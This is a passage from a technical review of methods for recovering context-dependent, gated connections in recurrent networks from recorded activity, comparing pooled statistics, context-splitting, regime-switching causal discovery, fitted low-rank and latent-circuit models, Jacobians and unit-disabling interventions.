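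Strong recurrent connections cause a different kind of error. Das and Fiete (2019), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits*, report that even sophisticated methods make systematic errors despite having large amounts of data from every neuron. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes these errors to a mismatch between the network's real dynamics and the statistical model. When activity is highly correlated, a mismatched model cannot fully explain the correlations with the true links, so it typically adds links that do not exist.

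A single ReLU can show how this happens. Suppose a has a standard normal distribution, and max(0, a) reaches unit d after one step and unit y after two, each with independent noise of variance 0.25. There is no link from d to y. A linear regression that predicts y from both a and d cannot reproduce the bend in the ReLU from a alone, but d contains the same bend, so the regression gives d a weight of about 0.27. More data makes this estimate more precise but does not move it toward zero. A model that allowed for the bend would give d a weight of zero.

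Gated networks are especially prone to this problem because no linear model with fixed weights can reproduce a gate. In the ReLU example the problem occurs without feedback, but strong recurrence makes it worse by spreading correlations through the network. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* also found larger errors with stronger coupling, although those errors came from unrecorded influences that were correlated over time.

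Das and Fiete propose recording the network far from its usual state. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), measuring activity after a simple suppressive input could reduce the bias. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes the researchers as suggesting that, with enough such data, simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. This is easy to try on an artificial network, but suppressing the units could also change which gates are open, so an experimenter would need to check the context during each recording.

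### How recovery changes with the network's activity

Even when a network's wiring is fixed, how well a method recovers it depends on the network's activity. In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 spiking neurons arranged in 64 small modules. They varied the noise, the strength of excitatory connections and the length of the neurons' output fibres. They then applied a version of transfer entropy designed for spikes to 200 seconds of activity from each simulation.

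Recovery was generally best at an intermediate balance of excitation and noise. With strong excitation and little noise, the neurons fired together in bursts, which makes direct influences hard to distinguish from indirect ones, while with weak excitation and a lot of noise, activity was mostly random. The best balance also varied with the length of the fibres.

The best recall (the share of true links found) ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, depending on fibre length and the cut-off for reporting a link. The best precision (the share of reported links that were real) ranged from 0.16 to 0.53. A stricter cut-off improved precision but lowered recall. These precision values are better than they look because real links are rare. In the networks with the shortest fibres, only about 1% of possible links existed, so random guesses would have a precision of about 0.01, while transfer entropy's best precision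 was 0.43.

If switching context changes how synchronised or noisy a gated network is, a method could report different graphs in the two contexts even if no gate changed. A useful control would be an ungated network with the same change in overall activity. If the links recovered from the control change by a similar amount, the difference between the gated network's two graphs is not good evidence of gating.

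In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) show mathematically that recovery can work well under the right conditions. Direct connections produce faster peaks in the correlation between two neurons than indirect paths do, so sufficiently precise measurements of fast correlations can isolate the direct connections. This does not require recording the whole network. In one example, they reconstructed connections from 200 neurons in a network of 1,000, using 5.6 hours of activity.

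The theory assumes that the network is in a steady state in which neurons fire largely independently. This excludes recordings in which a few shared patterns of activity change over time, and the trained flip-flop and decision networks use such changes to store and select information. The method also recovers each connection's weight multiplied by the receiving neuron's sensitivity, and a gate can change that sensitivity. Each context would therefore need its own steady-state recording, and the method would not apply while the network was switching between contexts.

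### Using pooled methods for exploration

Despite these problems, pooled methods are useful for choosing which links to test by intervention. They take little compute and need no context labels. Asadpour and Wong-Lin recommend Granger causality for initial exploration of large networks, and cite earlier work that found it more sensitive and specific than transfer entropy.

In Barjuan and colleagues' network, about 2,600 of the 261,632 possible directed links exist when the fibres are shortest. With the strictest cut-off, the best recall was 0.74 and the best precision was 0.43. If both occurred in the same simulation, the method would list about 4,500 candidates, including about 1,900 real links. An experimenter could then find almost three quarters of the real links by testing fewer than 2% of the possible ones. The true reduction in testing is probably smaller, because the two best values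 may come from different simulations.

A missing link is much weaker evidence than a reported one, because the pooled linear fit can miss real influences. It gives exactly zero for the context in the switch, for a sign-flipping gate with equal contexts, and for both causes in exclusive-or. An experimenter using a pooled graph to plan interventions should therefore also test a random sample of the pairs it leaves out. Some of those tests should change a possible source and a possible gate together, because changing the source alone may have no effect if the gate is closed.

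## Methods that let influence depend on context

Recovering a link that switches on and off requires some information about when it is on. The best source is a recording of the context itself. Without one, an analyst can look for long stretches in which the links stay the same, or fit a model flexible enough to infer from the units' own values when the link is on. Analysts who know less about the context have to assume more about how it behaves.

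### When the recording includes the context

The simplest approach is to split the recording by context and analyse each part separately. In the two-source switch, y(t+1) = c(t) a(t) + (1 − c(t)) b(t) + ε(t+1), a recording of 1,000 steps contains about 500 with c(t) = 1. A linear regression on those steps estimates a weight close to 1 for a and close to 0 for b, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The remaining steps give the reverse weights, so the analyst recovers both context-specific graphs.

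Saggioro and colleagues tested this on pairs of simulated series with a noise variance of 1 and 3,000 time steps. When they gave PCMCI the context at every step, it found at least 98% of the links in each design and wrongly reported about 1% of the absent ones. With ten series and 15,000 steps, it found essentially every link between different series but wrongly reported 8% of the absent ones, at a significance level of 5%.

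The alternative is to keep the recording whole and add product terms, which are extra inputs made by multiplying the context by each source. Regressing y on a, b, c, ca and cb gives, apart from noise,

y = b + ca − cb

which is the rule of the switch rearranged. The weight on ca is 1 because switching c from 0 to 1 raises a's influence by 1. The weight on a alone is zero, but this only means that a has no influence when c is 0. If the analyst had coded the contexts as −1 and 1, the same data would give a a weight of 0.5. So to find out whether a matters in any context, the analyst should test a and ca together. Testing ca alone shows whether a's influence changes.

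With two contexts, multiplying every source by c gives the same weights as splitting the recording by context. Product terms work better when the analyst knows some links are permanent. Leaving out the products for those links lets the regression estimate their weights from the whole recording, which lowers the standard errors of those weights by about 30%. Product terms also suit a gate that can open partway, because the analyst does not have to sort its values into groups.

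Product terms can help even when c is one of the recorded units but nobody has identified it as the context. The analyst can test the product of every pair of past values. With 100 units and lags up to 5, each target has 124,750 pairs. Once the analyst subtracts each series' average, the product of c and a has a correlation of 0.45 with the next value of y. About 200 steps would usually be enough to detect it, even with a simple correction for testing every pair. The search gets much larger if two units control the gate together, because there are about 20.7 million products of three past values. Trained networks are harder still because they mix signals, so there may be no single product that stands out.

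J-PCMCI+ comes from the same paper by Günther, Ninad and Runge as the analysis of the noise-free relay. It combines several data sets in one analysis and produces a single graph that includes contexts as extra variables. For the switch, an arrow from c to y would show that the context affects y, but not which source it lets through, so the analyst would still have to split the data afterwards. With partial correlations, the method would miss even that arrow, as a pooled linear fit does. J-PCMCI+ also assumes that the units under study do not influence the context.

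### When the network sets its own context

Splitting the data can create false links if the units influence the context, as in the earlier example where c(t) was 1 whenever a(t−1) + b(t) was positive. When c(t) is 1, a(t−1) can be low only if b(t) is high enough to make up for it, which creates a false link between a and b.

Günther and colleagues avoid this with a small change to the PC algorithm, which removes a link between two variables if it finds them independent given some set of other variables. Their version builds one graph per context and chooses the data for each test as follows:

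- If the set includes the context, the test uses only data from the context in question.
- If the set does not include the context, the test uses all the data.

In the example, the algorithm removes the false link at the first test. The set contains no other variables at that point, so the test uses the whole recording, where a(t−1) and b(t) are independent. The real link from b to y passes that test because b influences y when c is 0. But when the algorithm includes c in the set and tests only the steps where c is 1, it finds no dependence between b and y, so it removes the link only from the graph for that context.

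The rule works because the real changes and the false links occur in different places. A context can switch a link only by influencing the link's target, so c is among the target's causes and some test of the link will include it. The false links are between causes of the context, and a test that leaves out c can rule them out. This argument fails if a variable is both a cause and an effect of the context. That is normal in a recurrent network, where a stored bit affects later activity, which can then overwrite the bit. Unrolling the network over time would remove the loop, but Günther and colleagues leave time series to future work.

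The rule would also fail on a gate that flips the sign of an influence between equally frequent contexts. The first test uses the data from all contexts together, where the positive and negative influences cancel, so a partial-correlation test would remove the link from both graphs.

Günther and colleagues tested the method on random linear systems of eight variables, one of which was the context. The weights had magnitudes between 1.2 and 1.8, and the noise variance was 1 for every variable except the context. The method produced fewer false links than splitting the data did, but its false links increased sharply when it had to find the context's links without being given any of them. They suspect the increase came from the test they used for mixed categorical and continuous data, because a more flexible test reduced the errors of every method. When they supplied all of the context's links,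 simply splitting the data found the most true links but also more false ones.

When a network is recorded at every update, an analyst predicting the units at step t+1 can avoid much of this problem by grouping the data by the context at step t and including every unit's value at step t. Events at t+1 cannot affect the context at t, so this grouping cannot create a link to the target. The false link above appeared because the analyst grouped the data by c(t) while treating b(t) as the target, and grouping by c(t−1) removes it.

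Timing does not help if the recording omits a unit that influences both the context and the target. Suppose h is an unrecorded unit with the same distribution as a, c is 1 when a + h is positive, and y copies h with the usual noise. When c is 1, a and the next value of y have a correlation of −0.40, although a does not influence y.

### When the context is hidden but changes slowly

If the recording does not include the context, a method can try to infer it from the way the links behave. Regime-PCMCI, the method of Saggioro and colleagues, alternates between guessing the contexts and fitting a graph to each:

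1. Choose the number of contexts and the maximum number of switches, then assign the time steps to contexts at random.
2. Run PCMCI on the steps assigned to each context, and fit a linear regression for each series using only the causes it finds.
3. Predict every time step with every context's regression. Reassign the steps so that the total squared prediction error is as small as possible without exceeding the maximum number of switches.
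4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignment stops changing.

The result depends on the random start, so the method runs many times and keeps the run with the lowest error.

The limit on switches matters because a single time step gives little information about its context. In the switch, even a method with both regressions exactly right would put 19.6% of steps in the wrong context if it assigned each step to whichever regression predicted it better, because a and b are often close together compared with the noise. If it instead assigned steps in groups of five neighbours known to share a context, the error rate would fall to about 1.2%, and with groups of ten it would fall below 0.1%. In practice, the method also has to find where each stretch begins and ends.

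If the context changes at every step, the sorting also distorts the graphs. Each step goes to the context whose prediction happens to be closer, so a regression on the sorted steps gives the open source a weight of 1.03 and the closed source a weight of −0.03. Repeating the procedure does not change either weight. With about 1,900 steps in each context, an ordinary test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of giving a false positive for the closed source, and a longer recording would raise that chance.

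Saggioro and colleagues tested contexts that changed more slowly, every 70 to 100 steps. They simulated two series for 3,000 steps with a noise variance of 1, and gave the method the true number of contexts and switches. The table shows averages over 100 simulations of each design.

| What changes between contexts | Steps in the wrong context | True links found | Absent links reported |
|---|---|---|---|
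| Direction of the link between the series | 3% | 100% | 2% |
| Sign of the link between the series | 3% | 99% | 1% |
| Sign of one series' link to itself | 4% | 98% | 3% |
| Lag of the link, from 1 to 2 | 6% | 98% | 4% |
| Strength of one series' link to itself, from 0.8 to 0.1 | 43% | 81% | 11% |

The method fails in the last case because a mixture of the two contexts fits the data nearly as well as the correct division. Ignoring the contexts raises the error variance from 1 to about 1.18 when the strength changes, about 1.27 when the lag changes, and 1.67 when the link between the series changes sign. In the two-source switch, ignoring the context triples the error variance, from 0.25 to 0.75. The switch should therefore be easier for the method to handle than any of these three cases, if its contexts lasted as long as those in the simulations.

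Results with ten series were more erratic. Each recording was 15,000 steps long, with contexts lasting 300 steps each. Across 70 simulations, the method put an average of 11.7% of steps in the wrong context. The error averaged only 0.19% in 53 of them, so it must have averaged about 48% in the other 17, which is almost as bad as guessing. Saggioro and colleagues also found that a low prediction error did not identify the successful simulations, so someone analysing a real recording may not be able to tell whether the method has worked.

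The analyst also has to choose the number of contexts. In tests with two or three true contexts, a standard score that penalises extra parameters improved up to the true number and then levelled off. The method has also had some success on real data. It was run 100 times on 1,740 months of El Niño and Indian rainfall records, without calendar information. The 13 best runs found an influence of El Niño on rainfall in only one of the two contexts. On average, they assigned 70% of the months from June to September to that context, which is consistent with El Niño's known influence on summer monsoon rainfall.

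### Testing each link for a switch

Rabel and Runge argue that sorting the time steps by context first is a mistake, at least for long recordings. The sorting is never perfect, and a longer recording makes the later tests more sensitive to its errors. The weight of −0.03 on the closed source shows how this can happen. Their method instead tests whether each link switches at all, without assigning time steps to contexts.

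The method divides the recording into short blocks and computes a partial correlation for the link in each block. If the values vary no more than expected by chance, it runs an ordinary independence test. If they vary more, it checks whether the average partial correlation in the blocks with the weakest dependence is compatible with zero. If so, it marks the link as switching. Otherwise, it treats the link as permanent but varying in strength.

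PCMCI then uses these tests in place of its usual ones. In the first round it keeps every switching link, which gives a union graph. A further test identifies which combinations of open and closed links occur, and PCMCI runs again for each combination. According to Rabel and Runge, two rounds are usually enough.

In the two-source switch, the partial correlation between a and the next value of y, given b, is 0.89 when a's gate is open and zero when it is closed. In blocks of 25 steps, the closed-gate estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. Blocks that contain a switch are harder to classify. About a quarter of the blocks contain one if each context lasts 100 steps, but nearly all of them can if each lasts 25 steps. If the context changes randomly at every step, every block contains both contexts and the partial correlation is around 0.5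 throughout, so the method would indicate a permanent link.

Rabel and Runge provide one group of settings for contexts that last about 100 steps or more and another for general use. They find the method mainly worthwhile with more than about 1,000 steps. They also prove that the contexts must persist to some degree or follow another known pattern, unless the analyst makes strong assumptions about the data. Without such a pattern, different mixtures of contexts can produce the same overall distribution. According to Rabel and Runge, *Causal Discovery in Semi-Stationary Time Series* (2024) uses periodic patterns. This approach might suit a network whose cue changes on a fixed schedule.

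They also prove that, with a finite recording, no method can reliably distinguish a link that is sometimes absent from one that is sometimes very weak, unless the analyst rules out very weak links in advance. This applies to tanh gates, which never close completely, so the method needs the same minimum link size as the answer key.

In simulations with random linear systems, the new method got better at finding switching links as recordings grew longer, while Regime-PCMCI got worse. Rabel and Runge gave Regime-PCMCI the true number of contexts and a limit on switches, and counted only the runs that converged. Regime-PCMCI did well on some short recordings, but largely stopped converging when about three links switched independently. On time series, the new method's union graphs became less accurate as recordings grew longer, so Rabel and Runge recommend running ordinary PCMCI as a check. They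 implemented and tested the method only with partial correlations, so nonlinear links are untested.

### Neural models whose links change

A neural model can learn how links depend on the state of the system, but its design limits which gates it can represent. *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time-Series* (Balsells Rodas, Tu and Kjellström, 2021) introduced State-Dependent Causal Inference, in which every series has a state as well as a value, and the state of the source determines whether a link is open. One neural network takes a whole recording as input and estimates whether a link exists for each pair of series and each state. A second network uses those links to predict each next step, and the two train together on many recordings.

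This design can represent a gate held by a third unit only if the analyst supplies that unit's value as the source's state. For the two-source switch, c would have to be the state of both a and b. The model could then learn that the link from a is open in state 1 and the link from b is open in state 0. If the states are hidden, the model infers each series' state from the current value of that series. This cannot work for the switch, because a and b carry no information about c.

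Balsells Rodas and colleagues first tested their model on three series over 40 steps, with two states and no noise in the updates. It classified 93.8% of links correctly, compared with 66.4% for an earlier model that assumes a fixed graph. When the state was hidden but depended on the sign of the source's value, accuracy was still 92.0%. These systems match the model's assumptions, so the scores show that the training procedure works but not how accurate the model is with other kinds of gate. A variant designed to preserve more information about timing scored 50%, the same as guessing at random whether each link exists.

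Their other test used particles connected by springs that exert force in one direction only. Recordings lasted 80 steps, and the state changed every 10. Accuracy on new recordings was 97.1% with two states but 74.9% with eight. With eight states, each occurred only once in a recording, so the model had just ten steps of evidence for it.

In another version, the states changed when a particle hit a wall, which makes the context endogenous. The model classified 79.2% of links correctly and the fixed-graph model 68.6%, although their prediction errors were almost the same. Comparing prediction errors would therefore have revealed little about which model had the better graph.

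Generalised vector autoregression does not need a separate state, because its weights depend on the recorded values:

x(t) = Ψ₁(x(t−1)) x(t−1) + Ψ₂(x(t−2)) x(t−2) + … + noise

Each Ψ is a neural network that takes in the values at one lag and produces the weights for those values. It can represent the two-source switch exactly, with a weight of c on a and 1 − c on b. But it can make the same predictions with a weight of 1 on b, a − b on c, and 0 on a. Penalising large weights favours the first solution, whose weights always add up to 1, over the second, whose absolute weights average 2.13 in total. The first solution gives the right links for a and b, but it assigns no weight to c, which acts only by setting the weights on a and b.

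The weights for one lag cannot depend on values at another lag. If the previous step's context, c(t−1), selects between a(t) and b(t), the weights on a(t) and b(t) can depend on c(t) but not on c(t−1). When the context changes randomly at every step, the best fit gives each source a weight of one half, and the error variance is 0.75 instead of 0.25. This limitation is hard to see when the context changes slowly, because c(t) then usually equals c(t−1). With a 10% chance of a switch at each step, the error variance is 0.43, and with a 1% chance it is 0.27. The problem does not arise if the recording includes every unit at every update, because all of a unit's input then comes from the previous step.

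The analyst also has to keep the weights for each time step or average them within each context. Averaging over the whole recording produces a union graph, and taking the median can lose links. For example, if a gate is open at 5% of steps, the median weight of its link is zero.

Jacobian-based Granger networks place fewer restrictions on the gate. A single network learns to predict the next values from the whole recorded past, and the derivatives of its predictions serve as measures of influence. For the switch, a well-trained network would give the correct derivatives for a and b at each step, whatever the lag of the context. Its derivative for c is less trustworthy because the recording contains only c = 0 and c = 1. These data do not determine the slope at either value, so a network could predict perfectly with a slope of zero at both. Comparing the predictions for c = 0 and c = 1 avoids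 this problem.

Temporal autoencoders track how one series' influence on another changes over time. A network compresses the recent past of both series and predicts the target's next values. After training it once on the whole recording, the analyst replaces the source with a scrambled copy and measures how much worse the predictions become in each part of the recording. A network given only a and y has to infer the context c from their recent values. If contexts last 100 steps, it can infer whether y has been copying a, so the measured influence should rise and fall with the gate. If the context changes randomly at every step, recent values don't help predict it, so the best prediction is always half of a and the influence looks constant.

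### Dividing transfer entropy by state

Transfer entropy normally combines influence from all contexts into one number. Williams and Beer divide it into a state-independent part, which the source provides regardless of the target's past, and a state-dependent part, which requires knowing the source and the target's past together. When a target copies a random bit from the source, the transfer entropy is one bit, all state-independent. It is also one bit in the running-parity task, where an input of 1 flips the stored answer, but there it is all state-dependent.

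"State" here means the target's own past. In the two-source switch, the target's past is irrelevant, so the transfer entropy from a is entirely state-independent even though a gate controls a's influence. To detect the gate, the analyst has to replace the target's past with c. In a noise-free version where a, b and c are all random bits, a provides 0.5 bits about the next value of y once c is known. Of this, 0.19 bits are available without c, and the other 0.31 bits require knowing c.

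A state-dependent part is not evidence of a gate. Suppose y is the sum of a, c and noise, where a and c are now both normally distributed with variance 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The influence of a never changes, but Williams and Beer's measure classifies all the information a provides given c, 0.80 natural-log units, as state-dependent. This is because a and c are equally informative on their own, so the measure counts what each provides alone as shared. An experimenter would need an ungated control with similar signals to interpret the result.

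### Which methods suit which gates

The table compares the methods on five planted designs. A slow gate keeps its setting for at least ten steps, although the tests of Regime-PCMCI used stretches of 60 or more. A fast gate can change at every step. In the fourth design, the gate is a recorded unit that nobody has identified as the context. In the fifth, a link's lag switches between two values. None of the methods handles the open-ended lags of an unrecorded latch unless the maximum lag covers most of them.

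"Yes" means the method recovers how the link changes. "Partly" means it finds the link, or the periods in which the link is open, but not the full rule. "Tested" refers to the simulations described above, which used abstract series or particles rather than recurrent networks with planted gates. "Predicted" results follow from a method's assumptions and arithmetic on the switch, given a long recording and successful training. The fourth column, where the gate is unidentified, has no tested results, although this is the most likely situation in a trained network. Comparing the methods directly in that situation would be more informative than another test with an externally imposed context.

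| Method | Slow gate | Fast gate | Sign flip | Unidentified gate unit | Switching lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting by recorded context | Tested: yes | Predicted: yes | Tested: yes | Predicted: no | Tested: yes |
| Product terms for every pair | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes |
| J-PCMCI+ with a nonlinear test | Predicted: partly | Predicted: partly | Unknown | Unknown | Predicted: partly |
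| Adaptive tests for endogenous contexts | Unknown | Unknown | Predicted: no | Predicted: no | Unknown |
| Regime-PCMCI | Tested: yes | Predicted: no | Tested: yes | Predicted: partly, if slow | Tested: yes |
| Block-based tests for switching links | Tested: yes | Predicted: no | Predicted: partly, if slow | Predicted: partly, if slow | Predicted: yes, if slow |
| State-Dependent Causal Inference, context supplied | Tested: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: no | Predicted: no |
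| Generalised vector autoregression | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes, if gate and source share a lag | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes, if gate and source share a lag | Predicted: partly, if slow |
| Jacobian-based Granger network, derivatives kept for each step | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes | Predicted: yes |
| Temporal autoencoder | Predicted: yes | Predicted: no | Predicted: partly, if slow | Predicted: partly, if slow | Unknown |

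## Influence read from fitted models and from interventions

Most of the methods described so far test recorded activity for statistical dependence. An analyst can instead fit a complete dynamical model to the activity and read the influences from the model's parameters. With an artificial network, the analyst can also examine influence more directly, by taking derivatives of the network's own update or by disabling chosen units and observing what changes.

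### Fitting a low-rank network

Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, introduced Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories (LINT). It fits a recurrent network with one unit for each recorded unit, but restricts the weights. In the simplest case, called rank one, the weight from unit j to unit i is

J_ij = m_i n_j / N

where N is the number of units. The units' outputs, weighted by n, add up to one shared value, which then returns to each unit in proportion to m. A network of 512 units has 262,144 recurrent weights, but this form describes them all with 1,024 numbers. Higher ranks add more pairs of lists.

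To see how a gate appears, Valente and colleagues trained unrestricted networks on the context-dependent decision task, in which a cue determines which of two signals the network should report. Rank-one models fitted to the networks' activity reproduced it accurately. They also performed the task when connected to the original output weights, although the fit had not used the task's correct answers. Direct low-rank approximations of the original weight matrix needed a rank of four or five to do as well.

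The model's weights never change, so the gate must come from the units' responses. The context cues push two groups of units to different points on the tanh curve, where the slopes differ. The effect of signal A on the shared value is the average over units of

n_j × (slope at unit j) × (weight from signal A to unit j)

Suppose only the first group passes signal A on to the shared value. If the cue for context B adds 2 to that group's inputs, the slope falls from 1 to about 0.07, which reduces A's influence by 93%. An analyst would miss this gate by reading only the fitted weights, and also needs the slopes in each context.

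Valente and colleagues tested this mechanism by disabling groups of units. Disabling one group in the fitted model impaired performance in one context but not the other, and disabling the same units in the original network had the same effect. The groups were not apparent in the original network's weights, so inspecting those weights would probably not have revealed the gate they found by fitting the model.

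How well LINT recovers individual connections is a separate question. Valente and colleagues tested this on 512-unit networks that were themselves low-rank, using models of the correct rank:

| Task | Activity explained (R²) | Correlation with true weights | Correlation with true effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple decision | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Working memory | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.93 |
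| Context-dependent decision | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Matching two stimuli across a delay | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

The effective weights leave out any part of n that has no effect on the network's noise-free activity. They are the right target for someone who wants to know how the network performs its task. But if an experimenter changes unit j directly, the effect depends on all of n_j, including the part that the effective weights leave out. The correlation of 0.57 is therefore more relevant than the 0.99 for an answer key that lists the effects of single-unit interventions. The matching task has the best fit to activity but the worst recovery of both kinds of weight.

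### Finding a small circuit inside a large network

The latent circuit model of Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, describes a network's activity as a mixture of a few interacting nodes:

y = Qx, where dx/dt = −x + ReLU(w x + v u)

Here y is the activity of all the units, x is the activity of the nodes, u is the input, and w and v are the nodes' recurrent and input weights. Each column of Q is the pattern across units that corresponds to one node. The fit must reproduce both the activity and the task output.

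Langdon and Engel fitted an eight-node model, with two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice, to a 50-unit network trained on the context-dependent decision task. The model explained 96% of the variance in held-out activity. Its gate was inhibitory, with the motion-context node suppressing the colour nodes and the colour-context node suppressing the motion nodes. This resembles the hand-built ReLU switch, in which a negative input silences the unit carrying the irrelevant source.

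The fit had not used the network's weights, so the weights provided an independent check. Langdon and Engel combined them according to the patterns in Q, and the result had a correlation of 0.89 with the connections between nodes. They then tested the gate by changing the network. Weakening the connection from node j to node i corresponds to changing every weight in the network in proportion to the two nodes' patterns, q_i q_jᵀ. When they weakened the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes, irrelevant colour began to affect decisions on motion trials in both the small model and the full network.

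This test addresses a weakness of methods that only measure the information present in activity. A linear decoder recovered a strong motion signal from the network even when motion was irrelevant, whereas the latent circuit model showed that signal to be suppressed. Langdon and Engel conclude from interventions that methods that don't model interactions between the variables tend to identify representations that do not drive behaviour. Being able to decode a signal is therefore poor evidence that its gate is open.

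The same mechanism appeared in 200 networks trained from different starting weights, though its details varied. The networks fell into three clusters, two of which had asymmetric connections. Repeated fits to the same network agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.98, so the variation came mainly from the networks rather than the fitting procedure.

### Dividing a unit's input by source

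Current-based decomposition (CURBD) fits an unrestricted recurrent network and then splits each unit's input by source. The current from unit j to unit i at step t is the fitted weight multiplied by unit j's activity, W_ij r_j(t). Summing the currents from a group of units gives the input that group supplies over time.

A current measures what arrives at a unit, which may differ from what the unit passes on. In the hand-built switch, gate unit g1 receives a in both contexts, so the current from a to g1 is the same whether the gate is open or closed. The gate's effect appears one connection later, in the current from g1 to y, which equals a in one context and zero in the other. An analyst looking for gated influence therefore needs to examine the currents leaving a possible gate unit as well as those entering it.

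All of this assumes the fitted weights are right, but they were wrong in the *SynapsNet* comparison. Searches found no test of CURBD on a network trained for context-dependent decisions, so there are no recovery figures or inactivation results to compare with those for LINT and latent circuits.

### Switching between linear approximations

A fourth kind of model approximates the network by a linear system that changes as the network moves between states. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, a second neural network learns to choose a nearby fixed point e for each state. The linear system then follows

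a(t) − e = A(e) [a(t−1) − e] + B(e) [u(t) − u*]

where a is the system's state, u* is a reference input, and A and B are the network's Jacobians with respect to its own state and its input. Training penalises task errors, differences between the linear and original systems, and choices of e that are not close to fixed points.

In a 128-unit network that added up one of two signals over time, the gate appeared as a different arrangement of fixed points in each context. In both arrangements, one pattern of activity persisted and the others faded quickly. The selection vector measures how much of a small change to each unit carries over into the persistent pattern. It lined up with the relevant input and was nearly at right angles to the irrelevant one.

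The simplified decision network described earlier, with motion value m, colour value q and running total x, makes this concrete. Its selection vector, listed in that order, is

(c, 1 − c, 1)

When c is 1, a change to m persists in the total and a change to q disappears. When c is 0, the reverse happens. In a network with less exact gating, the irrelevant signal may take several steps to fade. A signal that shrinks to 0.8 of its size at each step still has 11% of its original size after ten steps, so whether the gate looks closed depends on the lag at which influence is measured.

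This account also helps reconcile the inhibition in latent circuits with earlier work in which irrelevant evidence seemed to enter the network freely. Langdon and Engel found selection vectors in their own networks and regard them as a local linear description of the inhibitory mechanism. The same gate can therefore look like a change in slopes, inhibition between nodes or a rotated selection vector, depending on which model an analyst fits.

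Training the linear system and the network together can alter the network. On the three-bit memory task, joint training changed the arrangement of fixed points even when it started from an already trained network. It did not change the decision network's arrangement much. An experimenter who has already measured an answer key would need to measure it again after joint training. The paper's main text reports no inactivation test of the gate.

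### Following the Jacobian step by step

With access to the network's equations, there is no need to fit anything to obtain its local influences. For the tanh update described earlier, the influence of unit j on a different unit i at lag 1 is

α s_i(t) W_ij

where α is the update's constant rate and s_i(t) is the slope of tanh at unit i's summed input. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the influence at longer lags, including every indirect path.

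In this formula, the slope s_i belongs to the receiving unit i, so in one step a gate can only scale every other unit's influence on i by the same factor. If a's influence on i is twice b's in one context, it is twice b's in every context. Selecting between a and b therefore requires intermediate units and at least two steps, as in the hand-built switch. Networks such as gated recurrent units (GRUs) can avoid this limit because their update multiplies signals.

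An analyst can use the rule to check graphs recovered from a fully recorded tanh network. If a method reports that, at lag 1, a's link to a unit closes while b's link to the same unit, with a similar weight, stays open, the result is probably wrong. Larger interventions can break the rule because they change the slope.

### Disabling units for part of a run

Jacobians describe the effects of small changes, while disabling a unit shows whether the network's behavior depends on it. Restricting the intervention to a time window can also show when it does. Torre and colleagues used such interventions on the network that imitated a process with hidden states. They started runs from the same states with identical random inputs for 60 steps. Silencing the "kick neurons" stopped the network from switching between regions of activity. Blocking the noise that other units sent to the kick neurons had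 the same effect, but silencing control units outside that pathway did not. Blocking the noise is the most relevant intervention here because it tests the influence of one group of units on another, not just the importance of a single group.

*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) disables units during chosen time windows to find those that the task depends on, then uses Jacobians to map how their influence on one another changes over time. The paper validates the method on two networks with known mechanisms. One is a ring attractor, which stores a position as a bump of activity on a ring of units. The method recovered the circuits that kept the bump still, moved it smoothly and made it jump. The other network had to infer the hidden state of a Markov process, and the units the method selected were as good for decoding that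 state as the full network.

The paper then applies the method to a context-dependent flip-flop, a network that stores a bit and uses a context signal to control its behaviour. Every unit in the network was purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed stable while a separate gating circuit reorganised. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuit, and inhibitory units became involved when the stored state changed. Averaging over the whole run would have hidden this difference in timing.

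The flip-flop network is the closest match among these studies to a trained network whose gates change while it runs. However, it was used to apply the method rather than validate it, so there was no independently known gating circuit to check the result against. As with the parity networks, finding a sufficient group of units also does not show how those units are connected.

A follow-up, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026), reports "high precision" on synthetic tasks and greater robustness than selecting units by correlation. Its abstract gives no precision figure, which prevents a numerical comparison with other methods. The follow-up also applies the method to networks trained on the Allen Institute's visual-behaviour data, where it identified a role for one class of inhibitory neuron in responding to unexpected stimuli.

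The result of disabling a unit depends on what value replaces its activity. In the hand-built switch, suppose the sources are uniform between 0 and 3.46 and each context occurs half the time. The table shows the average squared change in y after fixing g1 at three different values:

| Value given to g1 | Gate for a open | Gate for a closed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.00 | 0 |
| Its average over the whole run (0.87) | 1.75 | 0.75 |
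| Its average in the current context (1.73 or 0) | 1.00 | 0 |

Fixing g1 at its average over the whole run makes it look important even when its gate is closed. The intervention changes y because the connection from g1 to y always has the same weight, but g1 was contributing nothing before the intervention. Zero or the context's own average is the better choice here for finding the units that the network uses in a given context. The window should also lie within one context. If it covers both contexts equally, fixing g1 at zero gives an average effect of 2, which hides that the effect is present only half the time.

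### Clamping the inputs of a predictor

Sometimes an analyst has recordings of a system but cannot intervene on it. Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, propose intervening on a trained predictor instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Train any neural network to predict every series, then freeze its weights.
2. Set one series to an extreme value at one time step, usually its maximum, and rerun the predictor.
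3. Measure how much the prediction for every other series changes at each later step. The largest change gives the strength of the link, and its timing gives the lag.
4. Choose the number of links by balancing prediction error against the size of the graph.

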